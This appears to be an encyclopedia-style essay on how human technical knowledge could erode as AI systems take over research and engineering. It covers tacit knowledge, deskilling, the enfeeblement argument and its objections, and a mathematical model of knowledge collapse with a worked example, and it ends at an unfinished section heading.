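# Loss of human technical knowledge as machines take over science and engineering

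## What technical knowledge is and how a society can lose it

Technical knowledge is what people must know and be able to do to design, build, run, repair and improve a technology. Power grids, water treatment, vaccines and aircraft keep working because some people know how to maintain them and what to do when something goes wrong. For most of history, only people could hold this knowledge. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do a growing part of research, engineering and programming. This makes large-scale delegation possible, which means handing tasks to machines so that no person performs them any longer. If delegation went far enough, people might gradually stop understanding the systems that keep them alive while the machines went on working well. How likely that is, and whether people could undo it, depends partly on what kind of knowledge is at stake and where a society keeps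 it.

### Explicit and tacit knowledge

Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people can write down and copy, such as drawings, equations and code. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) quotes a definition of it, in connection with nuclear weapons, as knowledge that can travel "by impersonal means". Tacit knowledge is skill and judgment that people learn by practicing alongside those who already have it. The sociologist Harry Collins (2001) defines it as knowledge or ability that scientists can pass on through personal contact but have not, or cannot, set out in formulae, diagrams or instructions.

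Collins had found a clear case in the early 1970s, when he followed physicists trying to build a new gas laser, the TEA laser. A Canadian defence laboratory announced the device in 1970. It was small and fairly cheap, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. Journals carried articles about it, yet Collins (1974) reported in *The TEA Set* that nobody he had spoken to had built a working one from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on someone from one.

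He later explained one cause of failure in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). A large capacitor feeds the laser's top electrode. A circuit diagram can be correct without showing how long the wires should be, and someone working from the diagram would naturally stand this heavy component on the bench, which made the lead up to the electrode too long. A longer lead has more inductance, which opposes sudden changes in current, and with too much inductance the laser would not fire. People who had visited a working laboratory built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

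The experts did not fully understand the laser either. One physicist told Collins that he had four contradictory theories of how it worked. A source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very exactly, which one laboratory found impossible. Another laboratory built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American laboratory built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

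Tacit knowledge can sometimes be written down. Once somebody has noticed that the lead matters, one sentence is enough to pass it on. But people don't write down what they haven't noticed, or what everyone around them already does. According to The New York Times (2026), this is part of the reason scientists so often fail to replicate published studies.

### Where a society keeps its knowledge

Technical knowledge is held by individuals, by teams whose members have learned to work together, and in documents, tools, and the supply chains that deliver parts and materials. These depend on each other. For example, a university laboratory that set out to follow an article on the TEA laser needed the article's authors, parts manufacturers and a machine shop. The article gave scale drawings, instructions for making a special machining tool, and manufacturers' part numbers for the electronics, but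 the laboratory still began by telephoning the authors to check the tolerances, and then decided to contract out the machining of the electrodes.

Documents are the easiest of these stores to preserve, but they leave a lot out. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of research on solid electrolytes for batteries. The published papers do not record which ways of making a material tend to produce unwanted by-products, or which candidate materials several groups have tried and dropped. An AI system that has learned only from the papers therefore lacks this knowledge. If people stopped doing this research before machines had acquired comparable experience, the knowledge could be lost.

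Machines could acquire this knowledge, though. Bisht and colleagues also describe an experiment in which a machine learning model trained on records of unpublished failed syntheses beat experienced chemists at predicting the conditions for making new compounds. AI systems that run their own laboratories could build up similar practical records, in which case the knowledge would exist but people would not have it.

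### Specialisation, and a part that nobody understands

No single person understands a whole aircraft. The engineer who designs a turbine blade relies on metallurgists for the alloy, and neither could write the flight control software. Similarly, a surgeon could not build the hospital's scanner or make the anaesthetics. This ignorance is ordinary and mostly harmless because someone understands each part. The specialists have collective understanding, which means they can explain, check and rebuild the technology together but not alone.

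Heidari and Mohseni (2026) argue in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* that relying on an AI system differs from relying on a human expert. They accept dependence on an expert because the understanding still exists in a member of the community, whom others can question, contradict and hold responsible. If no human understands what an AI system has produced, nobody can be questioned or held responsible in this way, and the community's collective understanding has a gap, however reliable the output. Some philosophers see no such difference, because they hold that a source of knowledge need only be reliable.

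Holes of this sort in human understanding are not entirely new. As Heidari and Mohseni acknowledge, doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of how it works, and they still use lithium that way. People also built a working TEA laser before they agreed on a theory of it. Heidari and Mohseni think AI differs in how a hole could arise and who would be left to notice it. When people gave up a task in the past, the understanding usually moved to other people, such as specialists, toolmakers and teachers. An AI system can take over a task without any person acquiring that understanding. Earlier tools also left people to judge the results, whereas AI can do the checking too. Heidari and Mohseni argue for this contrast but do not measure it. The new possibility is that a vital system could come to contain a part that no person understands, and that people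 might have no independent way of telling when that part had gone wrong.

### Three dimensions of understanding

"Understanding" covers several abilities, and a community can lose them separately. Heidari and Mohseni distinguish three:

- Comprehension is people's ability to explain a claim, along with its assumptions, methods and limitations.
- Critical assessment is their ability to challenge and evaluate the claim and, when necessary, reject it.
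- Capability retention is the community's ability to go on exercising the skills it needs without depending wholly on a particular AI system.

An example from drug discovery makes the differences easier to see. AI has already proposed a drug candidate for dry age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease, although Bisht and colleagues point out that people specified the problem, supplied the data and decided what counted as success. Suppose that a machine develops a later drug without human help, and that the drug works.

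A society might lack only comprehension. Even if nobody could say why the molecule helps patients, doctors could test it against a placebo and drop it if it failed, and chemists could still find and make other drugs without the machine. Doctors already prescribe lithium without fully understanding why it works.

A society could lose the ability to assess technical claims critically even if its people kept their explanations and skills. For example, pharmacologists might understand a machine's explanation of how a drug works, and chemists might still know how to design drugs by older methods. But if the machine also ran the trials and analysed the data, and new results arrived faster than reviewers could examine them or in a form that outsiders could not reproduce, people would have no practical way to find out whether the explanation was wrong.

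A loss of capability would probably be the hardest kind of loss to notice. Everyone working on a new drug could explain it correctly and judge its trial well, even if no one had designed a drug without the machine for thirty years. The loss would cause no difficulty until the machine failed, or its owner withdrew it, at a time when patients needed a replacement drug.

In practice these abilities support each other, and a person who has never designed a drug is probably worse at spotting a bad one. Heidari and Mohseni expect critical assessment and capability to erode most easily, because people can often still follow an explanation of what an AI system has found. If they are right, good textbooks and fluent explanations would be weak evidence that a society still had its technical knowledge. For the same reason, they distinguish a verified finding, which someone or something has checked is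 correct, from an understood finding, which people can also explain, defend and contest.

### Degrees of loss

Deskilling is the decline of a skill that a person no longer practises. *When AI builds itself*, a report by the AI company Anthropic, quotes an employee who had written no code for about five months. If that employee's programming gets worse, they are being deskilled. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because machines did the work that people used to learn from. A deskilled programmer still knows what good work looks like and may recover with practice, whereas someone who never learned has no skill to recover or to teach others.

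There are early signs of conditions that might lead to never-skilling. Anthropic's December 2025 study of its own staff found that employees now went to Claude first with questions they used to ask colleagues, and some reported less mentoring as a result. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*, reported that the company's workforce was getting older and that it was hiring fewer juniors. Anthropic is one unusual company, and the people it did not hire may be learning elsewhere. Both reports suggest that beginners have fewer chances to learn at Anthropic, but neither shows that anyone has failed to learn.

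A loss of knowledge in individuals is also different from a loss in the whole community. Few physicists can derive all the results on which their instruments rely, but this doesn't hold physics back, because somebody can. A community can also lose a skill without any member forgetting it, if the people who have it retire and nobody has learned it from them. Never-skilling is therefore the more serious threat over several generations, even if deskilling shows up sooner.

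A loss is also worse if it is harder to reverse. While some people still have a skill, others can learn it from them. After that, people may be able to relearn it from records, and if the records are not good enough, somebody has to reinvent it. If every laboratory with a working TEA laser had closed in 1971 and left only its articles behind, Collins's evidence suggests that physicists would have had to work out again what the articles left out. They probably could have. Collins did not rule out independent reinvention, and he noted that a French laboratory and a British one were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version of the laser. But these laboratories were well equipped and staffed by trained laser physicists. A society that had lost laser physics altogether would have to start much further back. People might also relearn a skill from an AI that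 had taken it over, if the AI still worked and could explain what it did.

### How much AI does in late 2026

At the leading AI laboratories, AI now writes most of the code and does a growing share of the research. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports, from the company's stock market filing, that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026. Anthropic had put Claude's share of its merged code at more than 80% in May, and in the low single digits before February 2025. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the filing does not define a "contribution", and engineers still direct and review the work. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) gives Google's figure for April and says that engineers approve the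 code. It also cites a broader survey in which respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025. For research, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that AI agents succeeded on their own at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves finished models. Ideas still come mostly from people, though less exclusively than before. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea they identified behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For its November successor, some described working out ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent.

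### What kinds of evidence exist

A society-wide loss of technical knowledge would take decades or generations, and AI systems that can carry out long research tasks on their own are very recent. Nobody has observed the long-run outcome, so all the evidence is indirect. Philosophical arguments give reasons why delegation might end in lasting ignorance, but they don't establish how fast this would happen. Mathematical models show which assumptions lead to a collapse of knowledge and which do not, without establishing whether those assumptions hold. Communities have lost techniques in the past, but they had no machines that kept doing the work for them. Studies of pilots, doctors and accountants measure skill under automation, though only within single professions and in societies that still train experts. Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of AI help on learning, over periods far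 shorter than a career. Mathematics, science and programming, where AI already does much of the work, are closest to the case in question, but most people now working in those fields learned their skills before machines could do the job.

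## The argument that delegation leads to lasting human ignorance, and the replies

The worry that people will forget how their machines work is much older than modern AI. Twentieth-century fiction writers developed several versions of it, and computer scientists and philosophers have since turned it into an argument with testable premises.

### Three stories about forgetting

In *The Machine Stops* (1909), E. M. Forster imagined people living in separate underground cells, where a worldwide Machine supplies their air, food, light and conversation. The engineers who understood all of it are long dead. They left full directions, and each of their successors has mastered a portion, but nobody understands the Machine as a whole. When it begins to fail, people complain about the music and the smell of the bath water, then get used to them. Eventually the beds stop appearing, and the committee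 in charge of repairs admits that the Mending Apparatus needs mending. Forster blames specialisation for the lost understanding, and comfort for people's tolerance of faults that should have alarmed them.

In Isaac Asimov's *The Feeling of Power* (1958), people have lost arithmetic through disuse. They have relied on pocket computers for so long that nobody can multiply, and because computers design the newer computers, nobody knows how those work either. Aub, a low-grade technician who rebuilds ancient computers as a hobby, studies how they work and learns to imitate them on paper. He multiplies 17 by 23 in front of a general and a congressman, whose computer confirms the answer, 391. Aub has recovered the procedure but understands little of why it works. He knows that seven times three is twenty-one because the computer always gives that answer, and he struggles to explain why he writes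 a digit in one column and not another. The loss is easy to reverse because some old machines have survived and are simple enough for one person to work out. The congressman learns the method in about a week.

In Ted Chiang's (2000) story in Nature, gene therapy on embryos has produced "metahumans", who share their findings over a digital link that ordinary brains cannot use. Human journals carry only poor translations, so human scientists give up original research and turn to interpretation. They decipher metahuman papers, take apart metahuman devices to find the physical principles, and try to work out from a distance what a metahuman laboratory is doing. They make some progress, since experiments confirm one reading of papers that are ten years old. But their ignorance comes from having different minds and being unable to use the link, not from forgetting, so no amount of practice would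 remove it.

The modern argument is closest to Asimov's story, because it starts with people losing knowledge they no longer use. Its proponents think that recovering technical knowledge would be much harder than relearning multiplication.

### Enfeeblement

The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the argument in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), using the term "enfeeblement". *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) describes enfeeblement as the gradual loss of the knowledge and know-how people need to maintain their civilisation, and quotes Russell's image of people as "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines".

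In a passage that the Polish website Sztuczna Inteligencja reproduces, Russell roughly estimates that the more than a hundred billion people who have lived spent about a trillion person-years, or ten years each, learning and teaching so that civilisation could continue. Until now, each new generation has had to learn this knowledge afresh, because even written knowledge does nothing until it reaches somebody's mind. Machines can act on the knowledge they hold, so civilisation could continue without anyone having learned how it works, and people would lose their main practical reason for teaching it to their children.

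Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, adds that competition could push people to delegate. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he remarks that many people barely know their way around their own neighbourhood without Google Maps, and describes two ways people could lose control of more important things. AI may make the world more complex while people become less capable and know less. And if change speeds up, organisations may have to hand important decisions to AI to remain competitive. On this account, people might delegate even work they would rather keep, because rivals that delegated it would beat them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the process as countless small decisions, each of which makes it slightly harder to act without the machine.

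*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) uses "enfeeblement" more broadly, to mean people becoming physically or mentally weaker. It recommends that societies track attention span, numeracy, literacy and working memory so that somebody would notice a decline. These measures would miss most of the loss of technical knowledge, because a population could score as well as ever on all of them even if nobody knew how to build a gas turbine. Detecting that loss would require counting the people who could do particular jobs unaided.

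### The argument as numbered premises

Put as simply as possible, the argument has four premises:

1. Machines come to outperform people at designing, building, running and repairing technology.
2. When machines do this work better, people stop practising it.
3. People do not pass on skills that they no longer practise.
4. The fewer people who have a skill, the harder it becomes for others to relearn it.

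The conclusion is that a society which delegates its technical work will become ignorant of it and find this hard to reverse. The argument applies even if the machines are benign and reliable, and it gets stronger the better they work, because people then have fewer occasions to step in and learn. The loss would take only about the length of a career. If a field stopped training newcomers in 2030 and careers lasted forty years, the last people it trained would retire by about 2070.

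All four premises are empirical, but they need different kinds of evidence. Researchers can check whether machines outperform people by looking at fields where AI already leads, and in programming machines largely do. The same fields, along with studies of automated workplaces, can show whether people stop practising, and mathematical models can show when stopping would be rational. Controlled experiments can test whether people who rely on a machine fail to acquire a skill. The main evidence for the claim that relearning gets harder is historical, because nobody can run an experiment in which a society forgets a technology and then tries to get it back.

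Emmanuel Jeannot's *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) gives a reason to expect the second and third premises to hold in science. If an AI system can do in hours what takes a doctoral student three years, a laboratory has an incentive to hire fewer students and buy more computing. A trained researcher repays the cost of training over some thirty years of work and mentoring, whereas hardware is obsolete within three to five years, so its owners want to use it intensively right away. Students also learn things from a supervisor that no document contains, such as which questions are worth asking and when to distrust a result. Jeannot expects output to rise first, then the supply of trained scientists to shrink, and finally the ability to correct the AI systems to decline. If he is right, the figures most people watch would look excellent for years. He presents this as a risk and offers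 no hiring data.

The premises do not fully support the conclusion, because "people" could mean most people or everyone. If 99% of a million engineers gave up a skill, ten thousand would still have it, which may be enough to teach the rest. For the ignorance to last, practice has to stop almost everywhere, including in universities, armies, hobby clubs and countries that distrust foreign AI. The competition Hendrycks describes would put pressure on firms, but much less on a group that somebody funds to stay out of it. "Harder" also does not mean "impossible", and how much harder depends on whether the tools, records and suppliers have gone as well as the people.

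### Objections and replies

One objection is that science loses understanding all the time and does well anyway. Heidari and Mohseni give the example of researchers who now use statistical software instead of computing results by hand. In a bigger example from industrial history, Jeannot notes that factories wiped out craft skills within a generation and output per worker rose enormously.

Heidari and Mohseni reply that other people usually took over the understanding in such cases, and that with AI perhaps nobody would. They illustrate the difference with the four-colour theorem, the theorem that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in the 1970s with a computer that checked more cases than any person could. Mathematicians argued about whether this was a proof or only a demonstration that the theorem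 was true. They came to accept it partly because people had designed the overall strategy and could understand both the strategy and the program. An AI might produce a proof whose strategy no person has understood.

This reply works for tasks that people have handed over completely. It is much weaker while people still direct and review the machines' work, as engineers at the AI companies do with code, because some of those people can still understand it. So the objection fairly answers anyone who is alarmed by every new tool, but it doesn't apply to full delegation.

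Another objection comes from philosophers who study how scientists depend on each other. Scientists constantly use results they cannot check themselves. On a widely held view, this is reasonable only if they trust the colleagues who produced the results, and it makes sense to trust only someone who can answer for their actions. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that opaque AI breaks this arrangement. Ortmann disagrees in *Of opaque oracles* (2025), using the example of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts protein shapes. Biologists cannot follow how it reaches a prediction, but according to Ortmann they don't need to if trustworthy researchers have tested it adequately for the use in question. The philosopher Eamon Duede also accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on such systems, though he thinks the grounds for doing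 so are philosophically new.

Heidari and Mohseni answer Ortmann that reliability may be enough for knowledge but that science also aims at understanding. That won't persuade somebody who only wants the protein structures. A more practical reply starts from Ortmann's own condition that competent people have tested the system. Testing AlphaFold2 means comparing its predictions with structures that biologists have determined in the laboratory. Ortmann may well be right that relying on AlphaFold2 is reasonable now, but if laboratories gave up that work because the predictions were so good, then after a few decades there might be nobody able to test a successor on an unfamiliar kind of protein. Other AI systems could do the testing, but Jeannot points out that systems with the same underlying models and training data have the same blind spots, so their agreement proves little.

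Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, proposes that people weigh a machine's output together with their own reasons instead of letting it replace those reasons, which would keep them engaged and slow the decline of their expertise. Lange admits that this is demanding in practice. Suppose that a machine answers yes-or-no questions correctly 99% of the time and an engineer 80% of the time, and that their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on about a fifth of the questions, and the engineer will be right in only about one in 26 of those cases. An engineer who wants good results will soon defer to the machine whenever they disagree, and may then stop forming an opinion.

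The strongest objection is that a machine that knows everything could also teach it. The fourth premise assumes that the teachers are people. In the early 1970s, a physicist who wanted a working TEA laser had to talk to somebody who had built one. A machine that had built thousands could tell any number of pupils how long the wire should be and check their work at any hour. Heidari and Mohseni, who want to limit delegation, accept that people can gain genuine understanding with AI's help. If the machines are good teachers, relearning might be easier in a society of ignorant people than it is now.

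There are several objections to this, though none is decisive. Russell expects people to have fewer reasons to learn, and a good teacher does not supply them. Free university lectures on thermodynamics are already online, and most people do not watch them. Some very capable systems also explain themselves badly. Even the strongest grandmasters cannot always say why a chess engine prefers a move, and Jeannot worries about a dependency with no obvious way out, in which people need AI to explain theories as well as to produce them. The biggest difficulty is timing. A machine that has broken down cannot teach anyone to take over its work, and training an engineer takes years, while a city can go without clean water for only a few days. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), what matters is whether people can reverse delegation in practice, not whether they keep a nominal right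 to do so.

Machine teaching is therefore a stronger reply to the claim that human ignorance would last than to the claim that it would arise. A society that wanted its knowledge back could probably recover much of it within a generation or so, as long as the machines worked and their owners allowed it. The ignorance would last if nobody wanted to end it, or if the machines failed before people had relearned what they needed.

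Finally, people keep up skills they value, even when machines outperform them. Chess engines have been far better than people for years. Carter (2026), in *The Legibility Problem*, reports that the organisers of the World Computer Chess Championship ended it after the October 2024 event because making programs stronger no longer had real research value. Carter also writes that today's top grandmasters are stronger than any earlier generation because they study with the engines.

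But people play chess because they enjoy it, and fans want to watch other people play. Technical work such as boiler inspection has no such audience. Schreiber (2026), in *Math in the Age of AI*, expects the routine parts of mathematics to become recreation, as horse-riding and mental arithmetic have. Horse-riding shows how little a hobby can preserve. Plenty of people can still ride, but hardly anyone could run a city's transport on horses, with all the stables, fodder and farriers it would need. Much technical knowledge similarly depends on supporting facilities, supplies and trades. Chess is also cheap to practise, whereas nobody can run a nuclear power station or a chip factory as a hobby.

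Love of the subject may not be enough to sustain even mathematics, which needs little equipment. The blogger Rado argues that many mathematicians also work for the credit of being first and for a place in history. If AI takes those away, he expects a significant part of the profession to leave and funding to shrink afterward. Russell considers a hopeful possibility, a culture in which everyone learns for the sake of a richer inner life, but doubts that current trends lead there. Some useful skills would surely survive as hobbies, as amateur radio and metalwork do now, but the dull and expensive ones would need somebody to pay for them.

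### Could some science be beyond human grasp?

The argument so far has concerned things that people could understand if they made the effort, but Chiang's story raises the possibility that effort would not be enough. Duede and the sociologist James Evans come close to this idea in *After Science* (2025), where, as Heidari and Mohseni report, they observe that AI lets people control nature faster than they understand it. People's understanding might still catch up later. Jeannot goes further, because he thinks machines may produce theories that predict experiments very accurately but rest on intermediate representations no human chose, and that such theories could remain beyond the reach of human science.

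Carter expects something similar. AI systems may express their findings in concepts that do not match human ones, and groups of AI agents may develop their own conventions. After Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, appeared in January 2026, some of its agents stopped using English, although Carter concedes that the site was much closer to "AI slop" than to science. He proposes a "translation layer" of AI systems that explain discoveries instead of making them. Without something like this, he fears, many discoveries will go unused, because people cannot apply what they cannot interpret. This is true while people run the laboratories, factories and regulatory agencies, but if machines designed, made and prescribed a drug, the discovery could be used without being translated for people.

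Jeannot's fear of theories that no human mind can follow is in tension with his doubt, in the same essay, that AI can make conceptual leaps like Einstein's in 1905. He thinks language models only recombine what they have learned from people. If he were right, their theories would mostly consist of familiar ideas. They might be very long or complicated, but a team of specialists could divide them up, as engineers already do with an aircraft. The fear of theories no one can follow makes more sense for someone like Carter, who expects AI to change the concepts themselves.

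The physicist David Deutsch rejects the whole idea, because he thinks people can understand anything that can be explained. A post on the forum LessWrong, *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*, quotes the passage of *The Beginning of Infinity* in which he answers the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond the capacity of human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if this capacity is speed and memory, computers can supply more of both, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. He cannot see what else it could be, because a general-purpose computer can carry out any computation that another one can, given enough time and memory, and he thinks that brains are general-purpose in this sense. He told Horgan, in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, that "nothing worth understanding will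 always remain a mystery".

Many people seem unable to learn quantum theory, let alone anything stranger. When the host of the Dwarkesh Podcast raised a version of this objection, Deutsch replied that, except in cases of brain damage, the obstacle must be in a person's "software" and not in the brain's hardware. On this view, people can in principle change their software.

A commenter on the LessWrong post gave a better counterexample. At kindergarten age, the commenter could have learned to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic correctly, and so to perform any computation, but without knowing what the steps were for or being able to work them out again after forgetting them. Asimov's Aub is in much the same position with his columns of digits. Deutsch's point about computation gives good grounds for thinking that people could follow every step of any machine-made theory. To show that people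 could also understand any such theory, he needs the further claim that a human brain can learn what the steps are for within a human lifetime. Nobody has shown that this is always true or produced a theory for which it is false.

Deutsch's claim is also limited to what can be explained, and some results may have very little explanation. *Mathematics and AI* (2026) discusses the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra to which an AI found a counterexample in July 2026. The counterexample is only a few lines long and anyone can check it, but according to the article it teaches mathematicians almost nothing, so the result is verified yet hardly understood. Mathematicians may find a deeper reason for it, or there may not be one.

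For the systems that keep people alive, this dispute matters less at present than the loss of knowledge through disuse. Water treatment, power grids and most vaccines rest on science that people worked out, and would become incomprehensible only if machine-made designs gradually replaced them. Even then, Deutsch may be right that people could catch up with any machine-made science, but somebody would need a reason to start and would have to spend years doing it.

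## A mathematical model of people who stop learning because machines advise them

The argument from enfeeblement doesn't establish how much people would stop learning, or whether the decline would end before complete ignorance. In February 2026, three MIT researchers modelled an imaginary community whose members take advice from AI but still make every decision themselves. Their paper, *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), showed that people who each make sensible choices can together let their shared knowledge dwindle to nothing, and that more accurate advice makes this more likely.

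### Learning as a by-product

A doctor needs general knowledge, such as how diseases work and which treatments exist, and context-specific knowledge about the patient. In the model these are complements, meaning each is worth more to someone who has the other. In the basic version, context-specific knowledge is worthless on its own, so a doctor who has noted every symptom but understands no diseases cannot help.

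People learn about a particular problem and add to general knowledge through the same effort. A doctor who works through a difficult case learns about the patient and also adds a little to what medicine knows. The doctor is rewarded for treating the patient, but nobody pays for the addition to medicine, which mostly benefits other doctors later. If an AI solves the case, the doctor loses the main reason to make the effort that also helped maintain general knowledge.

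The model turns this into an estimation problem. Each person guesses two hidden numbers, one that is the same for everybody and stands for general knowledge, and one that describes the person's own situation. In the simplest case, people gain something only if both guesses are within one unit of the truth. The model measures knowledge as precision, which is one divided by the variance of the error, so higher precision means better guesses. X is the community's precision about the shared number. Each cohort makes its guesses, passes on what it has learned and gives way to the next. Meanwhile the shared number drifts at random, because new diseases appear and technologies change, so old knowledge gradually goes out of date. X changes from one cohort to the next like this:

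1/X(t+1) = 1/(X(t) + λ_G·I·e) + Σ²

Cohort t inherits general knowledge X(t) and adds λ_G·I·e to it, where λ_G is the general knowledge that one unit of effort yields, I is the number of people who pool what they learn, and e is the effort each person makes. The drift between cohorts then adds its variance, Σ², to the uncertainty.

People choose e by weighing costs and benefits. They stop at the point where a little more effort would cost them exactly what it was worth:

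ΔX · G(X) · λ_I · g(1/σ² + λ_I·e + τ) = e^(α−1)

The right-hand side is the cost of a little more effort, and α controls how steeply that cost rises. On the left, ΔX (a single symbol, not a change in X) is the extra value of getting both numbers right, and G(X) is the chance that the guess about the shared number is close enough. The bracket adds up what people know about their own situation: what they knew beforehand (1/σ²), what they learned through effort (λ_I·e, where λ_I is the amount learned per unit of effort), and the precision of the AI's advice (τ). The function g is how much slightly more precision improves their chances, and it shrinks as precision rises.

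More general knowledge therefore makes effort more worthwhile, and better AI advice makes it less worthwhile. The condition for effort does not include λ_G, because people get no reward for what they add to X.

### When knowledge collapses

Whether general knowledge survives depends on the elasticity of effort, which is the percentage by which people change their effort when its reward changes by 1%. In the model it equals 1/(α−1), and its critical value is 4 because of how effort and losses shrink when X is close to zero. G(X) is then proportional to the square root of X, so with an elasticity of 4, effort is proportional to X², as is the amount of knowledge that goes out of date. If the elasticity is lower, effort shrinks more slowly than these losses and knowledge recovers, but if it is higher, effort shrinks faster and knowledge falls toward zero.

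Below 4, any community that starts with some general knowledge settles at a single positive level. Better AI lowers that level, but knowledge doesn't collapse at any finite precision.

Above 4, there can be two stable outcomes. If a community starts above a tipping point, its knowledge converges on a high level; if it starts below, its knowledge falls to zero, which is knowledge collapse. More precise AI raises the tipping point, which enlarges the set of starting points that lead to collapse (its basin of attraction). It also lowers the high level, until that level meets the tipping point at what Acemoglu and colleagues call the complete-collapse threshold. Beyond this precision, the high level no longer exists and every community's knowledge falls toward zero.

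More accurate advice can leave people worse off in the long run. As advice improves, each further improvement has a smaller direct benefit, because someone who is already nearly certain about their own situation gains little from more certainty. It also does more damage, because losing general knowledge hurts more when little is left. Acemoglu and colleagues prove, under a mild condition on what people know beforehand, that long-run welfare rises with AI precision up to some best value, which can be zero, and then falls.

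### A worked example

Suppose α = 1.2, which makes the elasticity 5. Let ΔX = λ_I = σ² = 1, Σ² = 0.5 and λ_G·I = 20,000, and let X start at 1. Nobody has measured these quantities, so the numbers only illustrate how the model works.

Without AI, G(1) is 0.683 and g(1) is 0.242, so their product is 0.165. Effort e raised to the power 0.2 must equal this product, so e is 0.165 to the fifth power, or about 0.000123. Multiplying e by 20,000 gives 2.46, which raises X to 3.46. Drift then gives 1/3.46 + 0.5 = 0.789, so the next cohort inherits 1/0.789, or about 1.27.

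If everyone now receives AI advice of precision 1, which is as informative as what they already knew about their own situation, the only change is that g(2), which is 0.104, replaces g(1). Effort drops to about 0.0000018, the cohort adds only 0.036 to X, and the next cohort inherits 0.68. The table shows four cohorts, where success is the chance that a person gets both numbers right.

| Cohort | X without AI | Success without AI | X with AI | Success with AI |
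|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 46.6% | 1.00 | 57.5% |
| 2 | 1.27 | 50.5% | 0.68 | 49.8% |
| 3 | 1.42 | 52.4% | 0.52 | 44.5% |
| 4 | 1.49 | 53.1% | 0.42 | 40.6% |

The first cohort does much better with AI, and would have no reason to refuse it. By the second cohort the advantage has gone.

Effort falls so far mainly because its elasticity is high. The advice cuts the reward for effort by 57%, and people respond by cutting their effort by almost 99%. With an elasticity of 1, they would have cut it by a little more than half.

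Without AI, X settles at about 1.52 in any community that starts above about 0.009. With advice of precision 0.2, X settles at only about 0.95, and a community must start above about 0.07 to reach that level. X collapses completely once precision passes about 0.29, and advice of precision 1 is far beyond that threshold. In this example, even slightly useful advice lowers long-run success, though with other parameter values some advice would help.

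The collapse is also very slow. Once X is small, 1/X grows by only about 0.5 per cohort, so X would take more than 200 cohorts to fall below 0.009, the level below which the community could no longer recover by giving up the advice. If cohort 4 gave up the advice, the next three cohorts would inherit X values of about 0.60, 0.86 and 1.15.

Recovery is this easy because the model leaves out tacit knowledge, the need for teachers, and forgetting. Every cohort inherits, without effort, everything that earlier cohorts recorded, and can learn just as well as the first cohort did. X falls only because the world changes and people don't keep up, so it would never fall if Σ² were zero. The model is therefore a poor guide to whether people would forget how to treat water, since the chemistry of chlorine doesn't change. It fits better where machines keep redesigning a technology, so that what people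 learned about the last version no longer applies.

### If machines discover or share knowledge

The basic model assumes that AI contributes nothing to general knowledge. That assumption was already doubtful in February 2026, and AI has since produced new results, including a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Acemoglu and colleagues defend the assumption for fields where checking a result is slow or costly, but accept that AI can produce real novelty in games, algorithm search and formal proof.

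An extension of the model therefore adds "synthetic data", a fixed amount that machines contribute to general knowledge, X, in every period. General knowledge then never reaches zero, but more accurate advice still lowers it because people still cut their effort. In the worked example with advice of precision 1, a machine contribution of 1 per period would hold X at about 1.01, and a contribution of about 4.8 would restore the level of 1.52 that people reached without AI. People had been adding about 4.9 per period, so the machines would have to replace nearly all of the human contribution.

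Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, consider this the model's most vulnerable point. They cite AlphaFold's protein structures as general knowledge that a machine has already contributed. They also argue that the machine's contribution should grow with its accuracy instead of staying fixed, in which case better AI could raise general knowledge overall. AI might also help people share more of what they learn, for example by turning a doctor's notes on a difficult case into a publishable report.

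This is a good objection to the forecast of collapse. It is less reassuring about human understanding, because the model treats a machine's discovery as knowledge that people have as soon as it becomes public. X does not distinguish between verifying a finding and understanding it. In the example with a machine contribution of 1, people supply less than 4% of what enters the common stock of knowledge each period. They could use that knowledge to make good decisions, but the model cannot show whether they could explain or correct it.

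Another extension lets AI improve the pooling of human knowledge as well as give advice. In the basic model, more pooling always helps, because a larger I means each person's effort benefits more people. But effort falls so fast as advice improves that pooling has to grow exponentially to compensate. With α = 1.2, pooling would have to grow by a factor of more than about 12 for each extra unit of AI precision, or general knowledge would still tend to zero as the advice got better.

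AI can also pool knowledge badly. In a companion model, described in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues found that if an AI updates too quickly on what people believe, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves people's learning. Specialised AIs trained on local or topic-specific data improved learning, and replacing them with one global AI made it worse in at least one respect.

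### Deliberately limiting AI

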